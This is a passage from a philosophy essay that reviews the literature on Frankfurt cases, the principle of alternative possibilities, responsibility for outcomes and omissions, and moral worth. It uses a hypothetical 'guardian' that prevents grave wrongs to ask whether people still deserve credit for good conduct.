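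The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to refute PAP, but it also implies that the guardian does not reduce the credit the inspector is due. If earlier causes determine her refusal, a libertarian would deny her credit for it with or without the guardian. If they do not determine it, she could have taken the bribe, so praising her is consistent with PAP.

Fischer's reply to the dilemma uses the same point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, he supposes that the sign does determine Jones's choice and allows that Jones may not be responsible. But Black only watches, and something causally isolated from Jones cannot be what makes him blameless. So the lack of alternatives does not in itself rule out responsibility. A libertarian can answer that determinism had closed off the alternatives before Black arrived, so removing Black does not restore them and the comparison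 does not test PAP. That seems a fair defence of PAP, but it does not show that a guardian would make matters worse.

De la Torre Dwyer argues in *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention* that if Black is a real agent, who could decide not to intervene, the story contains alternatives after all. A guardian that could choose to be lenient might likewise leave the inspector a way to take the bribe. But PAP requires an alternative within her own power, and the guardian's leniency is not up to her.

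### Acting on the temptation

Other replies accept that nothing determines the choice and look for another way to make it unavoidable. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, quotes Derk Pereboom's best-known example in full before criticising it. Joe has bought a house and is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction for the registration fee, which he will probably get away with. Only moral reasons could lead him not to cheat, and he would first have to pay a certain amount of attention to them. He can do that at will, but even then he might cheat. Unknown to Joe, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would detect this level of attention and make him decide to cheat. Joe never pays that much attention to moral reasons, and he cheats without the device intervening.

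The device monitors Joe for a buffer, a step he has to take before he can decide to be honest, and takes over as soon as he does so. It therefore does not need to predict what he will decide. Yet nothing determines that he will cheat, because he could take that step, by beginning to pay attention, at any moment before he decides. Hunt independently devised a similar case, in which a man could decide against a revenge killing only if he first considered not killing.

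We can adapt Pereboom's case to praise. Suppose the inspector could decide to take the bribe only if she first felt strongly tempted. Strong temptation might arise at any point in the conversation, and without the guardian she could then give in or resist. The guardian would make her refuse as soon as she felt it, but she never does. She thinks about the families who would sleep in the flats and turns the money down. Nothing determined her refusal, but she could not have decided to accept.

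Hunt gives the example of a mother who dies rescuing her newborn from a burning building and never considers doing anything else. He thinks we would praise her just as much if a mechanism had been ready to make her save the child had she considered not doing so.

A guardian that watches for temptation needs less foresight than one that predicts decisions, but it has to interfere more, because people often resist temptation. Imagine that developers offer bribes to a thousand inspectors. A hundred feel strongly tempted, and about ninety of these would refuse if left alone. The guardian has to step in with all hundred to prevent about ten wrong decisions, because nothing yet determines who will give in. The other ninety earn no credit for refusing, because they lose the chance to do it themselves. Under such a guardian, people could earn credit for refusing only if they were never strongly tempted.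 Nobody would earn it for overcoming a strong temptation to do grave wrong, which is among the things people admire most.

The guardian could wait a little longer. Hunt observes that resisting a temptation may take several steps, such as considering the alternative, seeing a reason for it and giving that reason enough weight. Giving in presumably takes several steps too. A guardian might let the temptation arise and act only when it began to outweigh the inspector's concern for the families. Someone who quickly put the thought aside would then keep her credit. But if people sometimes recover after that point, the guardian will stop some who would have recovered. If it waits until nobody can recover, it stops no one unnecessarily, but a libertarian may then say that reaching that point was the real decision, and that the inspector could have reached it.

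Hunt needs only one case with a buffer, because a single counterexample refutes PAP. A guardian would need a buffer for every grave wrong that anyone might commit, and some people commit them without being tempted in any ordinary sense. A contract killer, for example, may treat murder as routine work. Hunt suggests that the best general trigger is considering the alternative. That trigger need not stop a crime novelist from thinking about murder, because Hunt distinguishes recognising that one might do something from considering whether to do it.

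He also takes seriously the worry that someone who never considered any alternatives would be too strange to count as a moral agent. This is less of a problem for a guardian's subjects, because they would still weigh alternatives on everything except grave wrongs, and many decent people already go through life without considering whether to kill anyone.

### What the buffer leaves open

Lockie, following Carlos Moya, objects that Joe is to blame only for not attending to his moral reasons. Attending to them was all he could have done, so it was all he was obliged to do. The objection relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", and Lockie notes that this principle and PAP differ mainly in what they imply about praise. The inspector ought to refuse the bribe and can do so, which satisfies the principle. A matching objection about her would have to be that she deserves credit only for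 not being tempted. If temptations simply happen to people, then not being tempted was not something she did. If she kept the temptation away by not dwelling on what the money would buy, then she could have dwelt on it, and PAP allows her credit for that self-control.

David Palmer and Christopher Franklin argue that Joe still had an alternative, because he could have avoided deciding to cheat at the moment he did. He could have started to attend to his moral reasons at that moment instead. The device would then have made him decide to cheat, but only slightly later, because it needed time to work. Hunt and Shabo reply that we do not hold people responsible in such a time-sensitive way. They seem to be right, at least about praise. The inspector deserves credit for refusing the bribe, but hardly any for refusing it at 10.14 rather than a second later.

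A more recent objection, in *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives* (2025), is that a buffer moves responsibility to earlier decisions, either provisional ones or ones that formed the person's character, and that these cannot be said to have been unavoidable. Hunt had answered an earlier version of this objection. He said that the earlier decisions might have had buffers of their own, and that in any case they don't explain why the person had no alternative. If a man's character had made it impossible for him to spare his victim, we might trace his responsibility back to how he acquired that character. But the man in Hunt's case could have spared his victim if the device had not been there, so he lacked an alternative because of the device and not because of his past choices.

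The outcome of this argument may not matter much for the inspector. Even a guardian that had watched her since birth would have left her free to cheat at cards, lie to her parents and accept small gifts from builders. If her credit for refusing the bribe has to come from earlier choices that could have gone wrong, she has made many such choices.

### Blocked pathways and parallel processes

A guardian might also work without a trigger. In a case Hunt published in 2000, Jones's own thinking leads him to decide to kill Smith, though nothing determines that it will. But by a freak coincidence, every neural pathway that could have led to a different decision is out of order. Hunt describes this as putting the walls of Locke's room inside Jones's head.

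Alfred Mele and David Robb had described another arrangement in 1998. Black starts a second process in Jones's brain, which runs alongside Jones's deliberation without affecting it. *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case* (Ginet and Palmer 2010) describes the case this way: Jones makes the decision on his own, but if he had not, the process would have caused it at exactly the same moment. The process does not need a sign of what he is going to decide.

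A parallel process would be much better than a buffer for an inspector who resists temptation. She could want the money badly, struggle with herself and turn it down, and the refusal would be her own. The process would produce a refusal only if she did not refuse on her own.

Critics question whether these cases really avoid determinism. If structures in Jones's brain rule out every decision but one, it is hard to see how this differs from determining that decision. Hunt is not sure that his blocked pathways avoid this objection. Moya Espí also requires rational control, which means that the person must be able to consider reasons and decide according to them while the process of deciding unfolds. In *Rescatando los casos Mele/Robb*, Rychter defends Mele and Robb against Moya Espí, arguing that their case refutes PAP even if the act has a deterministic cause, and that the agent exercises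 a relevant kind of rational control. A libertarian would presumably not accept the first claim.

The charge is weaker against a guardian than against Black, because Black leaves a single pathway open and a guardian would leave many. The inspector could refuse politely, lose her temper, report the developer to the police or ask a colleague to take over the file. If the guardian blocks only the pathways that end in her taking the bribe, her brain does not determine which of the others she follows. A libertarian could still say that something has determined that she will not take the bribe, and that only this matters for the credit she deserves.

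A guardian that used blocked pathways or parallel processes would also be harder to describe as leaving people alone. Black's device in the original case only monitors. This guardian would have to alter people's brains in advance or run a process alongside every serious moral decision they made, even for people who would never have chosen wrongly.

### Choosing well on one's own

Suppose one of these designs works and the inspector cannot decide to take the bribe. She may still have one of the small alternatives that remain in Frankfurt cases, which Fischer called "flickers of freedom". The twitch in Frankfurt's story is one, but an involuntary twitch can hardly be what makes Jones responsible.

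Naylor proposed a more promising flicker in 1984. Jones could not have avoided voting as Black wished, but he could have avoided doing so on his own, because Black might have had to make him do it. Likewise, the inspector could have avoided refusing on her own. *Robust Flickers of Freedom* (Robinson 2019) defends a version of this reply, on which Jones is responsible for his decision because he is responsible for making it on his own. Justin Capes and Philip Swenson go further, holding that Jones is responsible only for deciding on his own, not for the decision itself.

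This fits how we would talk about a guardian. If we learned that an inspector had refused a bribe, we would want to know whether she or the guardian had made that choice, and we would praise her only if she had.

Fischer replies that an alternative must be robust, meaning that it must help explain why the person is responsible. Cyr's *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities* sets out Fischer's reasoning. Defenders of PAP think alternatives matter because they give a person control over which path she takes. But if Black had intervened, Jones would not have acted freely. Fischer says it would be like alchemy if that possibility gave Jones control over what he actually does.

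Robinson, Capes and Swenson answer that people can freely fail to do something without deciding not to do it. Robinson's example is a man at a bus stop who sees his bus arrive and simply does not get on. They argue that Jones would likewise have freely failed to decide on his own, even though Black would then have forced the decision on him.

Cyr disagrees because Jones doesn't know that Black exists. As far as Jones knows, he can decide to kill Smith, decide not to, or put off deciding. It cannot occur to him that his real options are to decide on his own or to have Black decide for him. The man at the bus stop, by contrast, knows what he is passing up. Cyr concedes that if Jones knew about the device, not deciding on his own would count as a genuine omission.

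This concession matters a lot for a guardian, because everyone would know about the guardian. The inspector knows that if she does not refuse the bribe herself, the guardian will make her refuse it. She could let herself lean towards taking the money and leave the guardian to stop her. This knowledge is the most obvious difference between a guardian and Black, and it removes one of the main objections to flickers, so a defender of PAP has more reason to give credit to her than to Jones. Fischer's basic complaint remains. Cyr thinks that PAP's defenders are committed to alternatives that a person can bring about freely, and a refusal that the guardian produces is not one. But the inspector might freely do the leaning that triggers it. She has a reasonable claim to a robust alternative if the guardian responds to something she does, such as starting to plan how to spend the money, but not if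 it responds to a pang of temptation that she cannot help.

Stockdale (2022) tries to remove even this alternative. *Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Acting on One's Own* argues that, on the definitions of "on one's own" found in the literature, it is possible for a person to be unable to avoid deciding on his own. A guardian would not fit such a case, because it must be able to take over a person's decision, and if it did, she would not have decided on her own.

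### Is it enough to have the ability?

Some philosophers accept Frankfurt's verdict on Jones and keep PAP only for ordinary circumstances, since hardly anyone has a neurosurgeon waiting to intervene. This restriction would be of little use under a universal guardian, because an idle intervener would then be part of everyone's ordinary circumstances.

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara defend PAP differently, by arguing that Jones could have done otherwise in the sense that matters, because Black does nothing and so leaves Jones's general abilities unchanged. If responsibility requires only the general ability to do otherwise, Jones meets that requirement, and so does an inspector whose guardian has left her alone.

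Cohen, in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, argues that this is not enough. In Vihvelin's own terms, a person has the narrow ability to do something if she has the necessary skills and capacities. She has the wide ability if she also has the means and the opportunity, and nothing outside her stands in the way. Cohen imagines that a gunman threatens to kill a bystander unless the swimmer Michael Phelps immediately swims 200 metres of butterfly. If Phelps is in a pool, he may be responsible for not swimming. If he is walking in a dry part of the Grand Canyon, he obviously isn't, although he still has the narrow ability. So if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, it must require the wide ability.

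Vihvelin would then have to show that Jones keeps the wide ability to choose differently when Black acts on an early, involuntary sign. Cohen argues that Jones loses it. His story resembles Levy's about Jillian but leads to a conclusion that Frankfurt could accept. Julie stands on a cliff, across a gap from an injured camper. If a sign in her brain showed that she was about to decide to step off towards the camper, Black, who is hundreds of miles away, would press a button and a bridge would appear. Julie knows this but goes to a concert instead, and Black never presses the button. She was surely able to help, and any explanation of why she was able to must mention what Black would have done. If Black can give Julie a wide ability without doing anything, Cohen sees no good reason to deny that Black can take one away from Jones in the same way.

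A defender of PAP might reply that "could have done otherwise" has a sense that ignores people like Black, since what someone can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, says he once had some sympathy for this response but now thinks it fails. He compares two thefts. In one, kleptomania makes Ann steal a bag, and we excuse her. In the other, she steals it for her own reasons, but a latent kleptomania would have made her steal it if she had decided not to, and we do not excuse her. For PAP to give both verdicts, we must hold her kleptomania fixed in the first theft and ignore it in the second, yet the thefts differ only in what caused her to steal. Kaiserman argues that the cause may therefore explain her responsibility, and the specially chosen sense of "could" may add nothing. Frankfurt made much the same point in 1969.

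If general ability were enough after all, the inspector's credit would depend on whether the guardian watched her from outside or had altered her brain. Vihvelin's narrow abilities depend only on what a person is like in herself. A guardian could watch the inspector from outside all her life without removing her narrow ability to decide to take a bribe, which is little more than the ability to weigh up an offer and say yes. Cova and Naar might disagree, since they think a magic necklace that Mary never took off could make her someone who can swim. But if the guardian had blocked pathways in the inspector's brain, she would lack the ability in herself, and a defender of PAP could no longer say that only her circumstances stopped her.

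## Is there credit for a good result, or for refraining, when the guardian guaranteed it?

Frankfurt's argument is about decisions and acts, such as Jones's vote or the inspector's refusal of a bribe. A guardian against atrocities is meant to guarantee a result, that nobody is murdered, mostly by ensuring that people refrain from murder. Philosophers who agree with Frankfurt about acts often disagree about responsibility for results and omissions. So even if the inspector deserves credit for refusing the bribe, it does not follow that a nurse deserves credit for not killing her patient.

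### Results that would have come about anyway

In 1978 Peter van Inwagen proposed that someone is responsible for a result of her act only if she had the power to prevent that result. He thought Frankfurt's example could not refute this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Jones's vote. Even if Jones is responsible for voting Republican, the Republican would have got the extra vote however Jones deliberated, so it is harder to treat the extra vote as Jones's doing.

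The answer depends largely on what we count as a result. Suppose a passer-by pulls a drowning child out of a river, and a guardian would have saved the child if she had not. That the child is saved is what Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, call a consequence-universal, a type of outcome that different chains of events could bring about. The child's coming out of the water in this woman's arms is a consequence-particular, which by their definition would have been a different event if it had come about in a different way. The guardian guaranteed only the type of outcome. The passer-by could have prevented the particular event by walking on, so van Inwagen's principle allows her credit for that event, but not for the fact that the child is alive, which is presumably what the parents want to thank her for.

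*Reply to van Inwagen* quotes a later version of the principle, on which someone is responsible for a fact only if he was at some time able to act so that it would have been false. Under a new guardian, this principle would treat generations differently. A man who was thirty when the guardian began operating was once able to kill someone, so the principle allows him credit for never having killed anyone. It denies that credit to his granddaughter, who was born afterwards and was never able to kill. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends a thesis that sounds weaker, that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have acted differently on at least one occasion. The granddaughter meets that condition, taken literally, because she could have lied to her parents.

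William Rowe offered a counterexample to van Inwagen's principle in 1989. You are on a train heading for a safe stopping point. You throw a switch that sends it onto another track, where it kills a dog tied to the rails. Unknown to you, Peter was ready to throw the switch if you didn't. You could not have prevented the dog's death, but Rowe holds that you caused it and are responsible for it. Van Inwagen's defenders could answer that you are to blame for throwing the switch and for the particular death you produced, and that we confuse this with blame for the fact that the dog died.

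An example from Fischer and Ravizza makes this answer harder to accept. Charlie and Betty, who don't know about each other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If Betty's shot means that Charlie is not even partly responsible for the fact that the president was killed, then by the same reasoning Betty isn't either, and nobody is responsible. The rescue case has a similarly odd result. The guardian did nothing, so it did not save the child, and if the passer-by deserves no credit for the child's being saved, then nobody does.

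But inevitability does sometimes excuse a person. In another of their examples, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't keep it from hitting the city, but she can deflect it to a less populous district. If she does, she is responsible for where it lands, but surely not for the fact that Washington is bombed.

Fischer and Ravizza separate these cases by testing the sequence of events in two parts. The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, as guidance control requires, and the process that leads from the act to the result must be sensitive to what the person does. To check the second part, we imagine the person acting differently and leave out anything that was only waiting to step in. Joan fails this second test because the missile is already in the air and will hit the city whatever she does. The passer-by satisfies it, because the child would have drowned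 if she had walked on and the guardian had not stepped in.

On this test, a guardian that waits leaves people more credit for good results than one that acts early. Suppose the guardian had strung nets along every river, and one had caught the child. Someone who lifted her out would deserve thanks for getting her warm sooner, but he would not have saved her life.

### The rescue in equations

A small causal model makes it easier to see what the passer-by does and does not contribute. Let R be 1 if she rescues the child and 0 if she doesn't, let G be 1 if the guardian steps in, and let S be 1 if the child is saved. Two equations describe the set-up:

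G = not R

S = R or G

She rescues the child, so R = 1, G = 0 and S = 1. To see whether the outcome depends on her, we set R to 0 and recompute G and S. G becomes 1, and S is still 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives S = R or not R, which is true whatever she does.

To see whether she caused the outcome, we hold G at its actual value, 0, and change R to 0 again. This time S becomes 0. A definition of causation developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl counts her rescue as a cause because the outcome depends on what she did once we hold a suitable part of the actual situation fixed.

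*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) uses models of this kind to define responsibility for outcomes, and applies them to a Frankfurt case. Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, Black would have handed him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. In the model, Smith dies if Jones poisons or shoots him, Jones shoots only if Black manipulates him, and Black does so only if Jones has not used the poison. If we treat the manipulation and the shooting as one step, the equations are the same as in the rescue. The poisoning causes the death on all three main definitions of causation that Beckers compares. He regards the case as a standard example of early preemption, in which one cause cuts off a backup before it starts.

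The model also covers a bystander who watches from the bank, whose inaction would set off the guardian to save the child. On Beckers's own definition, her inaction does not cause the child's safety, though the rescuer's act does. His definition adds the condition that a cause must have an alternative that would not have led to the same outcome along the same path or part of it. The bystander's only alternative was to rescue the child herself, which leads to the child's safety by a shorter version of the same path. Another definition he discusses lets causation pass along a chain, which suggests that her inaction did cause the child to be saved. He calls this kind of implication absurd in a parallel case, where an assassin who doesn't shoot would count as causing a death by leaving it to a colleague.

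The bystander case illustrates that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. Carolina Sartorio drew on this point in 2012, in work that includes a successor to van Inwagen's principle. According to the encyclopedia, the successor may handle cases like Rowe's better. In 2005 she had proposed that, if the usual further conditions hold, responsibility for an act carries over to an outcome exactly when the act causes the outcome. According to a review of her later book, *Causation and Free Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an outcome need not depend on its cause. Together, these claims make the passer-by responsible for the child's being saved, and they support Rowe's verdict about the dog.

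David Lewis's theory of causation, which Jovanović sets out in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, also counts Jones as the cause of what he does. On this theory, one event influences another if slight changes in when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second does. A cause is linked to its effect by a chain of such influences. Black guarantees exactly the behaviour he wants, so the state of Jones's brain at the start has no direct influence on it. Lewis therefore added a middle link, at a moment after Black has read Jones's brain but before he would have taken over. The passer-by's case needs no middle link, because the guardian guarantees only that the child survives. If the passer-by had swum more slowly or made for the other bank, the child would have come out later or somewhere else.

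Knowing that someone caused a good result doesn't settle how much credit she deserves for it. Beckers suggests measuring her degree of responsibility by adding two parts. The first is how much she thought her act raised the probability of the outcome. The second is how much she thought it raised the probability that she would be the one to cause it, multiplied by a weight, α. Suppose the passer-by is sure she can save the child. Without a guardian, her act raises both probabilities from 0 to 1, so her degree of responsibility is 1 + α. If she knows an infallible guardian is watching, she is certain the child will live either way, so the first part drops to 0 and her degree of responsibility is α. If she has never heard of the guardian, as Jones has never heard of Black, it stays at 1 + α, because the measure uses her own beliefs.

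An account based purely on dependence sets α at 0, which leaves the passer-by with no responsibility for the result. Beckers argues against this with the example of a firing squad of ten, in which each member may be certain that the prisoner will die whatever he does. If only the probability of the death counted, none of them would be responsible for it. The example does not settle how large α should be, so it leaves open how much the guardian reduces the passer-by's responsibility.

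Beckers also thinks responsibility requires less than praise does. He would decide on praise by asking whether the outcome was better than the alternative and what hardship the act involved for the person. The child would have been safe in any case, so the rescue made very little difference to her. But the passer-by still went into the cold water, and the guardian did nothing to lessen that hardship.

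### Refraining from the impossible

A guardian would guarantee that people refrain from wrongdoing far more often than it would guarantee that someone is rescued. In the encyclopedia's example, Emily gets credit for not cheating on a test. If she had no means of cheating, she seems to deserve no credit for not cheating on that occasion. Van Inwagen gives an example about blame, in which Bob looks out of his house, sees a man being beaten and robbed, and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to him, every telephone in the city is dead. Bob may be to blame for not trying to call, but he does not seem to be to blame for not calling.

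A nurse on night duty has a patient who has left her money in his will. It occurs to her that she could give him an overdose and nobody would notice, but she dismisses the idea because he trusts her. A guardian would not have let her kill him. If she is like Bob, she deserves no credit for not killing him. A guardian over acts would have jammed the syringe, but she could still have tried, so she can have credit for not trying. Under a guardian over decisions, van Inwagen's reasoning would deny her even that credit.

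Fischer and Ravizza once accepted this view of omissions while rejecting it for acts. In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer mentions his view that a man can be responsible for saving a child even if he couldn't have done otherwise. But in 1991 he and Ravizza claimed that a person is responsible for failing to do something only if she was free to do it. According to the encyclopedia, Fischer explained the difference by saying that responsibility always needs some form of control. A person who acts can guide what she does even without an alternative, but a person who omits to act has nothing to guide, so her only possible control is the power to do what she omits. On this account, the passer-by would keep her credit for the rescue, but the nurse would get none for sparing her patient.

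Frankfurt replied in 1994 that the distinction between acts and omissions is too shallow to support such a difference. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson 2016) discusses his example of Stanley, who deliberately keeps still for five minutes in an empty room, unaware that someone would have stopped him if he had tried to move. Frankfurt held Stanley responsible for the fact that nothing moved in the room. Stanley does appear to be controlling his body, and the nurse likewise decides to leave the syringe alone. On Frankfurt's view, she is as responsible for not killing her patient as she would be in a hospital with no guardian.

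According to Cyr's *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, the reply helped to change Fischer's mind. By 1998 he and Ravizza had retracted the simple asymmetry and were asking whether the state of affairs was sensitive to what the person did. The nurse seems to pass this test, because if she had given the overdose and the guardian had stayed idle, the patient would have died. In 2017 Fischer returned to part of his earlier view by distinguishing simple omissions, which consist entirely in how someone's body moves or keeps still, from complex ones, which also involve the outside world. He now holds that responsibility requires the ability to act only for complex omissions. On that view the nurse can have credit for keeping her hand off the syringe, but not for the fact that she didn't kill anyone.

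Cyr objects that this makes responsibility for omissions depend too much on physics. If determinism is true and takes away our alternatives, as Fischer allows it might, parents who let their child starve would not be responsible for failing to feed her, though they would still be responsible for what they actively did.

### From sharks to heroes

Swenson thinks that the trouble with omissions spreads to acts. He begins with an example of Fischer and Ravizza's. John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save her, and is too lazy to try. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. John seems not to be responsible for failing to save the child. Swenson then changes the story in small steps:

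1. The sharks are in a pen, but an evil observer would release them if John jumped in.
2. There are no sharks, but the observer would give John an irresistible urge to stay out of the water if he seriously considered a rescue.
3. John saves the child without much thought, and a benevolent observer would have given him an irresistible urge to do so if he had seriously considered not doing it.

Swenson finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could affect John's responsibility. So if John isn't responsible when there are sharks, he isn't responsible for the rescue either, and Frankfurt's argument fails. In every case, some factor makes the outcome inevitable without helping to bring it about. Frankfurt's defenders say such factors are irrelevant to responsibility, but most of them also want to say that John isn't responsible when there are sharks.

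The designs for a guardian correspond to different steps in Swenson's argument. The observer with the pen acts after John has jumped, like a guardian over acts. The observer who watches for serious consideration acts before a decision, like a guardian over decisions. So whether the nurse deserves credit may depend on which step of the argument, if any, we can reject.

Fischer and Ravizza try to distinguish the penned sharks from the free-swimming ones. Their test leaves out the observer's release of the sharks, because it was only waiting to happen, but keeps the free-swimming sharks, because John's own jump would have led them to attack. Swenson answers that John's jump would equally have led the observer to open the pen. His objection also applies to a guardian that reacts to the nurse's hand on the syringe or to the passer-by's walking on, so the test gives the nurse and the passer-by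 less secure credit than it first appeared to.

Randolph Clarke would reject the next step of the argument. He proposes that someone is responsible for not doing something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. Surprisingly, this means the nurse gets no credit for not killing under a guardian over acts, because she could not have killed even if she had intended to. She may keep her credit under a guardian over decisions, because it would have stepped in before she formed the intention. The principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), by contrast, favours the guardian over acts, since that one leaves her decision open.

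Swenson objects that, on Clarke's view, someone can be responsible for an act but not for knowingly refraining from the alternative. Suppose Jones votes for candidate A on his own, knowing that he is thereby refraining from voting for B. Black would have intervened only if Jones had formed an intention to vote for B. If Jones is responsible for voting for A, he is surely also responsible for refraining from voting for B, but Clarke's condition rules that out. This seems a serious problem under a guardian, because many good acts are also refusals to do wrong, as when an inspector turns down a bribe.

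Sartorio argued in 2005 that an act can cause an outcome that would have come about anyway, but an omission cannot. On this view, the passer-by caused the child's survival, but the nurse's restraint did not cause her patient's. The equations don't support this distinction. Let N be 1 if the nurse refrains, let G = not N, and let L, which is 1 if the patient lives, be N or G. Apart from the letters, these are the same equations as in the rescue, so Halpern and Pearl's definition counts her restraint as a cause, and so does Beckers's. Anyone who wants to treat her differently from the passer-by has to bring in the difference between acts and omissions from outside the model. Against Sartorio, Swenson argues that Stanley seems to have caused the stillness in the room, even though the room would have been still anyway.

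Cyr accepts Swenson's steps but argues in the opposite direction, that because John is obviously responsible for the rescue, he is also responsible for failing to save the child when there are sharks. Cyr explains our resistance to this conclusion much as Frankfurt explained the appeal of "I had no choice." People who can't help usually do nothing for that reason, but the sharks weren't why John stayed on the beach. If he told the child's parents that he couldn't have saved her, that excuse would have nothing to do with his reasons for staying. Cyr also mentions that Florian Cova found people's intuitions about the sharks quite mixed.

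Swenson trusts his verdict on the sharks more than Frankfurt's on Jones, partly because sharks are more realistic than brain chips and partly because David Widerker's question about what Jones should have done instead makes Swenson less sure that Jones is to blame. That question raises no such doubt about the nurse or the passer-by, who did what they should have done. So the case for starting with the sharks is weaker when the issue is credit, and Cyr's direction looks better for good conduct. Even philosophers who accept Frankfurt's verdict on acts disagree about whether to extend it to omissions, and Metz (2024), in *Why there are no Frankfurt‐style omission cases*, argues against doing so.

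This may matter less for the nurse than the argument suggests. Cyr reports that Swenson later proposed that John is exactly as blameworthy with the sharks as without them, but for fewer things. Cyr doubts that this works as a general account. If it applies to the nurse under a guardian over acts, she deserves as much credit as she would in an unguarded hospital, but all of it is for deciding to leave the syringe alone and none is for her patient waking up the next morning. Under a guardian over decisions, someone who accepts PAP cannot give her credit for that decision either, which leaves much less that she could deserve credit for.

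## Does moral worth depend on what a person would have done otherwise?

Immanuel Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts rightly, but his act has no moral worth. Kant complained that such a motive's agreement with morality is "only very contingent and precarious". The same motive would lead the shopkeeper to cheat if cheating were more profitable.

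Kant seems to object to what the shopkeeper would do in other circumstances, but a guardian can change what he would do. If his only fault were that he might have cheated, a guardian strict enough to rule out cheating would remove that fault, and his honesty would then have moral worth.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, describes a similar world, in which some invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably lead to right actions, so a profit-seeking shopkeeper always charges fair prices. Arpaly thinks he would still seem to act well by accident. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a fine novel. The shopkeeper likewise charges fair prices for a reason other than what makes them right. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, agrees that the shopkeeper would deserve no credit even if self-interest led him to do right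 with extreme reliability.

A guardian that prevents grave wrongs makes right conduct certain without making anyone's motives more reliable, as the invisible hand does with fair pricing in Arpaly's example. A contract killer whom the guardian will always stop is as certain not to kill as a nurse devoted to her patients. If moral worth required only reliable conduct, his not killing would have as much of it as hers. Moral worth must therefore depend on something about their motives, though perhaps a good motive must also be firm.

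### Which motive?

On an account that goes back to Kant, a right act has moral worth if the person does it because it is right. Barbara Herman, Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King are modern defenders of this view. Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend the other main account, on which the person has to do it for the reasons that make it right. The building inspector meets the Kantian condition if she turns down the bribe because refusing is her duty, and Arpaly's if she does so to protect the families in the flats.

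Arpaly argues that wanting to do right is not enough to deserve praise. Ron, an extremist, thinks that killing is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that killing her would be wrong, but her being Jewish is not what makes it wrong, and Arpaly denies that he deserves praise.

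Arpaly also argues that a person can deserve praise without wanting to do right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that this is stealing and that he ought to turn Jim in. She thinks Huck deserves praise if he helps because he has come to see Jim as a person, even though he never concludes that helping is right.

Singh thinks that a person can satisfy either account and still do the right thing by accident. Suppose a surgeon saves a stranger from a snakebite because saving lives fascinates him, much as draining venom might. He sees nothing morally important in it, so Singh doubts that he deserves credit for doing right. In another of Singh's examples, Anna tells a friend a painful truth because she cares about honesty, but she doesn't care about her friend's feelings. Telling the truth is the right choice on balance, but Anna never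 weighed anything against it. In a third, Simon helps a friend move house because he thinks it is right, but he also thinks that doing right means helping friends and harming enemies.

Singh therefore combines the two accounts. In his view, the person must act on moral reasons strong enough to make the act right, and must do so because she takes them to be that strong. He thinks Huck may meet this condition by tacitly treating Jim's personhood as a moral reason while telling himself that he is doing wrong. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, also reject the choice between the two accounts. They look at what makes wrong acts worse and conclude that more than one kind of motivation can affect an act's moral worth.

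An inspector who refuses because of the families, and who treats the danger to them as decisive, meets Arpaly's and Singh's conditions for moral worth. If she would also say that she refused because it was right, she meets the Kantian condition too. A guardian that does not intervene plays no part in her reasons, as Frankfurt argued about Black, so on all these accounts her refusal has the same moral worth as it would have without a guardian.

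These accounts also suggest that a lot of ordinary restraint never had any moral worth, so a guardian could not take that worth away. Most people who walk past a stranger do not think of attacking him, so they have no reason, good or bad, for leaving him alone.

### Doing right by accident

In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Isserow (2019) identifies two demands that philosophers make of any theory of moral worth. One is that a praiseworthy act must not be right merely by accident. The other, which she calls the pertinence constraint, is that only the motives that actually led to the act should determine its worth. Each sounds reasonable, but they are hard to satisfy together.

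Kantians use the first demand against people who act out of kindness. In an example Isserow adapts from Herman, someone sees an artist struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and rushes to help. Herman argues that such a person would have been just as likely to help a thief. In Sliwa's example, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to spare her great embarrassment. Sliwa asks what Jean would have done if the only way to spare her friend had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. Isserow replies that few people are so indiscriminate in their wish to help, but she accepts that the wish itself does not guarantee that they will act rightly.

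The second demand rests on examples like one from Markovits, in which a dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers. If her dog had been in danger too, she would have saved the dog instead. That does not seem a reason to withhold praise for what she actually did.

The conflict arises because the natural way to show that an act was no accident is to show that the person would also have acted well in other circumstances, which we are supposed to ignore. Sliwa tries to avoid this by holding that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right. Someone who knows this could not easily have been mistaken, so her good conduct has some stability. Isserow finds the requirement too demanding. She imagines a man who sees a drowning child but wonders whether a rescue would violate his duties to himself. He is only slightly more confident that he ought to save her than that he ought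 not to, so he doesn't know that it is right, yet he dives in and brings her out. Isserow thinks he deserves praise. She also wants a theory of moral worth to allow for worthy acts by children, who usually have little moral insight, and by people with a bad past who are starting to behave better.

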